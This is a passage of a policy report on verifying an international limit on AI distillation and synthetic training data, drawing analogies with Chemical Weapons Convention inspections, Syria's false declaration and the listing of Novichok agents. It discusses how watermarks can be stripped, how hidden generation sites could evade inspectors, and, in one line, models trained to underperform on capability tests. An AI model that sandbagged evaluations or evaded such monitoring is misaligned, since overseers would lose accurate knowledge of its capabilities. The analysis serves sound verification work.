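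Mathematics and code are hard to watermark. After "7 × 8 =", a model has only one good next token, whether it is green or red. The watermark has to go into the wording around the calculation, so mathematics and code, which distillers want most, have less room for it than an essay does.

Determined evasion is a more serious limit. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), Pan, Liu and colleagues tested whether a student model could lose the watermark inherited from its teacher but keep what it had learned. Two of their three methods removed the watermark completely, and one of those also preserved the benefit of distillation with little extra computation.

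A positive result would therefore be strong evidence that the student had trained on the provider's text, and a negative result would be only weak evidence that it had not. But a positive result would not show where that text came from. People often post AI answers on public websites, so a developer could say that its model had picked up the mark from the web. That explanation would be harder to believe if the trace were strong or concentrated in a narrow skill. Before relying on either sign, an agency would have to measure how much of the mark appears in models that picked it up only from the web.

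### Comparing models without a mark

Where no watermark exists, investigators can look for a teacher model's writing patterns in the student model's output. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues tried this in *Who Taught You That?*, another 2025 paper, using a student's answers to identify its teacher from a fixed list. Overlap in words and phrases was unreliable. Grammatical patterns, such as a preferred order of nouns and adjectives, worked better because students tended to copy them from their teachers.

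This method can identify the teacher model only if that model is on the list of candidates. If the real teacher is a secret, unreleased model, the test can at best identify the candidate most closely related to it.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena reported firmer numbers in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, also from 2025. Their test runs the same prompts through two models and checks whether the outputs agree more often than those of unrelated models. On more than 600 models, it found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived ones, and 90 to 95 per cent of the models it flagged were derived.

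These rates are probably too optimistic for distillation. The test is for models that began as a copy of another model's parameters, which leaves many similarities. A student trained only on a teacher's text may have started from completely different parameters. The models tested were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters.

The share of correct flags also depends on how common derived models are. If an agency screened 500 models, 10 of them illicit students, with a test that catches 85 per cent of students and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other models, it would flag eight or nine students and about ten other models. The agency could use those results to decide whom to question, but not to accuse anyone.

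An agency that had a copy of a declared data set could test whether a model had trained on those particular passages. Such tests rely on a model's tendency to give a higher probability to text it has seen. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, by Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), examined one of the strongest of these tests on models of up to a billion parameters. Given one passage that a model had trained on and one that it had not, the test identified the first less than 70 per cent of the time in realistic conditions, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

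Combining many passages could give a clearer answer about a whole data set. But the tester would need comparable text that the model had certainly not seen. The method also requires many similar models for comparison, which is expensive when the models are large.

### When the provider generates data for itself

Everything the providers found in 2026 depended on their interests conflicting with those of some of their customers. Anthropic wanted to stop people from collecting its model's answers, so it searched its traffic and gave up revenue to block them. A provider that generates training data for its own next model has no outside customer to detect and no reason to search its traffic.

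The usual signals are also missing, because one employee can start the job from an internal account, without thousands of accounts, false names, resellers or shared payment cards. A watermark is no check either, since the company decides whether its model's output carries one. A test for the teacher model's traits would find them in nearly every model the company makes, because its successive models share data and methods.

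The remaining way to identify training data is by the pattern of requests, such as tens of thousands of similar problems sent in quick succession with nobody reading the answers. An agency could look for such patterns by running its own classifier on the sealed logs described earlier, which would include internal jobs if the rules covered them. The classifier would run inside a secure cluster that released only totals. A company would find this more acceptable than letting inspectors read its research, though it might still object that the totals revealed its priorities.

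Such a classifier would flag a lot of permitted work. A company that tests a model before release also sends it tens of thousands of similar problems. So does a team making a smaller, cheaper model for customers, which the agreement might allow. The classifier could separate bulk generation from conversation, but it couldn't identify which bulk job was for a restricted model.

To tell training data from ordinary output, inspectors would need something that serves the purpose plant design serves in chemical inspections. A training-data job has recognisable components around the model: a file of problems, a program that grades the answers, and a storage location for the answers that pass. Inspectors could ask which training runs read from that location. A pre-release test also has problems and a grader, but it produces a score, and no training run should need the answers.

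An agreement could require the company to label each large internal job with the training run it was meant for, and each declared run with the jobs that supplied its data. If inspectors found that a job had produced 30 billion graded solutions for a small customer-service model, but the model had trained on only 1 billion tokens, they would have a reason to ask about the rest. The company might have a good explanation, since developers discard most of what they generate, as in *s1*. It could also have copied the solutions for another project before the inspectors arrived, and the job, the label and the small model would still look correct.

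## Production that is never declared, and lists that fall behind

If a government does not declare a plant, the OPCW cannot select it for random inspection, and inspectors have no routine right to enter it. In June 2025 an attack reportedly hit an Iranian facility next to a declared site and a laboratory that tests samples for the OPCW. Iran had not declared the facility and may not have been required to. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session* (2025), the organisation therefore had no mandate to inspect it or monitor its data.

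The treaty leaves it to governments to act on suspicions about such places. They can ask for an explanation or demand an inspection.

### Clarification requests and challenge inspections

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out a way to question a member's compliance without sending inspectors into the country. A member can ask another to explain anything that raises doubts about its compliance, and the other must answer within 10 days. The member can also make the request through the Executive Council, which can have a group of experts examine the available information if the answer is inadequate. If the doubt is not resolved within 60 days, the member can ask for a special session of the Conference.

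Benin, Chad and Mauritania used this procedure in June 2025, when Sudan faced allegations of using chemical weapons. Sudan's replies reached all members in letters dated 23 June. The procedure was quick, but the only new information came from the accused government. The Director-General said in July that the OPCW had not received sufficiently substantiated evidence for the allegations.

A challenge inspection is much more intrusive. It follows these steps:

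1. The requesting state sends the Council and the Director-General a request that names the site and gives the grounds for suspicion.
2. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and passes it to the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.
3. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. This takes three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.
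4. The accused state must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, unless both sides extend it.
5. The inspectors report to all members. The Council then considers whether the accused state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right.

The inspection goes ahead unless 31 Council members vote within 12 hours to stop it, so the accused state's allies cannot block it by abstaining or delaying. The accused state itself can delay longer once the inspectors land. If it uses all its time, about five days pass between the notice and the inspectors' entry, the same as the minimum notice for a routine inspection of a Schedule 3 site. In the meantime, inspectors can check lorries leaving the site.

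No member had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024, more than 27 years after the treaty took effect. In the treaty's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested a challenge inspection. A request has to include the supporting evidence, which may reveal an intelligence source. If inspectors then find nothing, the accused government can present the result as proof of innocence. The Council can also consider charging the accuser for the inspection if it finds that the request was an abuse. The accuser may also expect a challenge in return.

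In 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites a week after the chemical attack on Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. An inspection would have tested the procedure, but the OPCW already had unusually wide access to some Syrian sites and still had not been able to determine what Syria was hiding.

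### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries removed these in 2014 and destroyed them, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared. This would have ended the programme if the declaration had been complete.

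An OPCW team began checking Syria's declaration in 2014. Whenever it found a gap or contradiction, it recorded an "outstanding issue" and kept it open until Syria supplied enough information to resolve it. By the end of 2024, the team had raised 26 issues and closed seven. Syria's 20 amendments, described earlier, resulted from this questioning.

The Council had ordered inspections twice a year at two sites of Syria's military research centre, with access to every room in every building. In November 2018, inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical in samples from one of the sites, Barzah. The OPCW reported that inspectors raised the finding again on their November 2024 visit and still received no technical information that would let them close the question.

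Other evidence came from the weapons' use. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once on the town of Al-Lataminah in March 2017. Abdulghany explains in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that the Council inferred from the attacks that the earlier declaration and destruction had not covered the whole programme. In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what was missing. Syria did not do so, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended its voting rights.

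President Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors in. According to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme, besides the 26 declared ones. By May 2026, inspectors had visited over 20 declared and undeclared sites. Samples from buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. In May 2026, inspectors also found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. UN News reported that some were of the type used at Ghouta.

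Evidence could disappear even when the government cooperated. In January 2026 inspectors went to a site near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons. The cylinders were gone, and over a dozen large storage containers had been emptied. Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed by a scrapyard, according to OPCW (2026).

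Syria amended its declaration again in June 2026, and in July the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, with 19 of the 26 issues still open. Qatar had proposed the decision, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said 66 members had co-sponsored the proposal. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs by September, but Deutsch reported in November that the OPCW might have to pause this work for lack of money.

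The OPCW said publicly for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, while the government that filed it was still in power. The OPCW was right, but its persistent questioning established only that something was missing, and Syria kept and used chemical weapons in the meantime. Inspectors learned much more about what was missing and where it was after a change of government, which no treaty could have brought about.

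### A nerve agent that was on no list

Syria hid weapons that it had a duty to declare. Novichok nerve agents were a different problem, because the treaty's Schedules did not list them during its first 23 years.

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s and 1980s. Vil Mirzayanov, who had worked in the programme, revealed the programme's existence in 1992 and published chemical structures in a book in 2008. Governments moved to add the agents to the Convention's schedules only after someone had used one.

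| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Attackers in Salisbury, England, poison the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok |
| October 2018 | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States propose adding two families of such agents to Schedule 1 |
| January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the change |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference approves it, along with a Russian proposal for further entries |
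| 7 June 2020 | The new entries take effect |

That was 27 months after the poisoning and about 20 months after the proposal. These were the first additions to the Schedules since governments agreed on the treaty.

The attack was still illegal, because the general purpose criterion also covers unlisted chemicals, but routine monitoring depends on the lists. Before June 2020, a plant making a Novichok would have had to declare it only at 30 tonnes a year, the threshold for unlisted organic chemicals containing phosphorus or fluorine. Some laboratories now have to declare at 100 grams, and governments must give notice of every international transfer.

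Listing the agents earlier would probably not have prevented the attack, because the amount was tiny and whoever made the poison was very unlikely to declare it. Listing does have more modest benefits, since lawful laboratories must then account for what they hold, and a government found with an undeclared stock cannot claim it had no duty to report it.

Changing the Schedules can take nearly a year even when nobody objects. The Council has up to 90 days to make a recommendation, and members then have 90 days to object. The change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies members that it has been approved, unless they agree on a different period.

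### How large a hidden generation site would be

A secret chemical plant needs precursors, which someone must make or buy, and it leaves waste that inspectors can sample years later, as they did with the barrels in Syria. Generating text in secret takes chips, electricity and a model, which may be one that anyone can download. The site gives off heat while it runs, but there may be nothing there to sample once the operator has moved the files elsewhere and wiped the disks.

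How easy undeclared production would be to find depends mostly on its size. The table assumes, as before, that each chip generates 1,500 tokens a second for a model with 100 billion active parameters. It also assumes that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. The three quantities are roughly the amount generated for *s1*, the estimate for the Claude case reported in February 2026, and the amount of synthetic data produced for Phi-4.

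| Chips | Power | 300 million tokens | 32 billion tokens | 400 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 kW | 7 hours | 31 days | 13 months |
| 100 | 140 kW | 33 minutes | 2.5 days | 31 days |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 20 seconds | 36 minutes | 7 hours |

A model with ten times as many active parameters would take about ten times as long. Real services also run slower than this, so the times are closer to minimums than to forecasts.

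Eight chips use about as much power as a home charger for an electric car, so no grid company would notice them. A hundred could share a building with offices. Ten thousand need 14 megawatts, which requires a substantial grid connection or a private power station, and their cooling equipment may be visible from above. A government could put the site inside a military base with its own generators, but it would still have to obtain the chips.

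Chip sales are probably the best outside evidence, since few companies make the most capable chips and those companies' records are often in another country. But a small number of missing chips would be hard to detect. If a registry accounted for 99.9 per cent of the roughly 4 million chips that Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, 4,000 would still be missing, and together they could generate the 32 billion tokens in about an hour and a half.

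Insiders are a less certain source of information. The Soviet biological weapons programme had tens of thousands of employees who might defect. A handful of engineers could run an eight-chip server, and they might not know what the data was for.

### Which hidden sites would matter most

An agreement could ignore small sites that run downloadable models without losing much. They would be very hard to find, and finding one more would do little to limit what the next model could learn, because developers outside the agreement could generate the same data openly.

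A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would be a serious violation, but more because it could train models than because it could generate unreported text. It could complete a training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about four days, based on the earlier figures. An agency would be looking for such clusters even without a duty to report generated text.

The hardest case is a small site with a copy of one of the strongest models. It could produce the most valuable data, and neither its power bill nor its chip purchases would stand out. The operator would have to be the developer, someone the developer had given a copy, or a thief. Guarding the model's parameters is therefore likely to help more than searching for buildings. An agreement could require developers to declare every place that holds a copy and to log each transfer. Inspectors could check the declared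 copies but could not prove that no others existed.

### What a challenge inspection could find at a data centre

Suppose a government suspects that an undeclared warehouse is generating training data and requests an inspection under rules like the treaty's. In the five days before inspectors enter, the operator could send the 32-billion-token dataset abroad hundreds of times and then wipe the disks. The treaty's controls on what leaves the site would not help either, because they apply to goods vehicles. Someone carrying a drive in a pocket may leave unsearched, on foot or in a private car.

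An inspection could still show that the site existed. An operator might remove eight chips overnight, but removing a thousand servers with their cabling and cooling in five days would be difficult to hide. If the agreement made it a violation to run a large cluster without declaring it, inspectors could establish the violation by counting the chips, without finding any generated text. Electricity bills might also show how long the chips had been running.

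This is a strong reason to make operators declare their sites as well as their output. If operators had to declare only their output, one caught with an unlisted cluster could say it had generated very little, and the evidence to contradict it might already be gone.

The results of hidden generation might also reveal it, as the use of Syria's hidden weapons revealed them. If a developer released a model much stronger than its declared computing power and data could explain, other governments would have grounds to request clarification. But the developer might have found a better training method, and by then the model would already exist.

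### Keeping the lists current

An AI agreement that listed models by name would fall behind much faster than the Schedules did. If governments had started to list GPT-4 when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and had taken as long as they took to list Novichok agents, the entry would have come into force 27 months later. By then OpenAI had also released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3. Even an uncontested change, which takes nearly a year, would be too slow.

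A rule based on measured capability would not need to name models. It might cover any model that does at least as well as a fixed reference model on agreed tests, from the day its developer first uses it. Similarly, many entries in the Schedules cover whole families of compounds, including some that nobody has yet made.

A chemist can identify a compound's family from its structure, but a model's measured capability depends on how it is tested. Longer thinking raised the *s1* model's competition score from 50 to 57 per cent without changing its parameters, so a limit of 55 per cent would cover the model only when it was allowed to think for longer. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests. The agency would need to keep some questions secret, set the amount of computation a model may use on each, and test models before release.

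Delegated updating would let the agency's technical staff add a model or a type of output to the list at once, with members free to overturn the decision within, say, 90 days. The risks favour listing first and debating afterwards. A provider whose harmless model is listed by mistake does some unnecessary paperwork for three months, but if the staff wait and the model's output turns out to be highly effective for training other models, nobody can recall the data it has already generated.

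Governments may dislike being bound by officials they did not elect, and a new entry on the list would still bind companies only through domestic law. In early 2026, only 131 of the treaty's 193 members had reported laws covering all the initial measures it requires. Thirty-six had reported partial laws, and the other 26 had none or had sent no information. A law could require companies to follow the agency's list as updated, so that parliaments would not have to vote on every model, though some constitutions may not allow this.

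Better lists would do nothing about sites that are never declared. For those, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that anomalies in monitoring data automatically trigger challenge inspections. This would address the main reason such inspections go unused, because no government would have to reveal a source and a negative result would embarrass nobody.

An agency would need to set the trigger carefully. If it monitored 1,000 locations every month and 1 per cent of honest ones looked suspicious each time, it would face about 120 false alarms a year, more than half the number of industry inspections the OPCW carried out in 2024. It could resolve many of them by requesting clarification, such as asking an owner to show where 2,000 missing chips had gone, and send inspectors only if the answer was unconvincing.

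The reliability of automatic triggers also depends on who supplies the data. An undeclared warehouse has no agency meter, and a government hiding such a warehouse may control the grid company whose figures would reveal it. Satellite images and chip makers' sales records are more useful because other countries can supply them. Inspectors would still need the suspect government to let them in after a trigger, but a refusal would be public, and other members could respond to it without having to explain why they had been suspicious.
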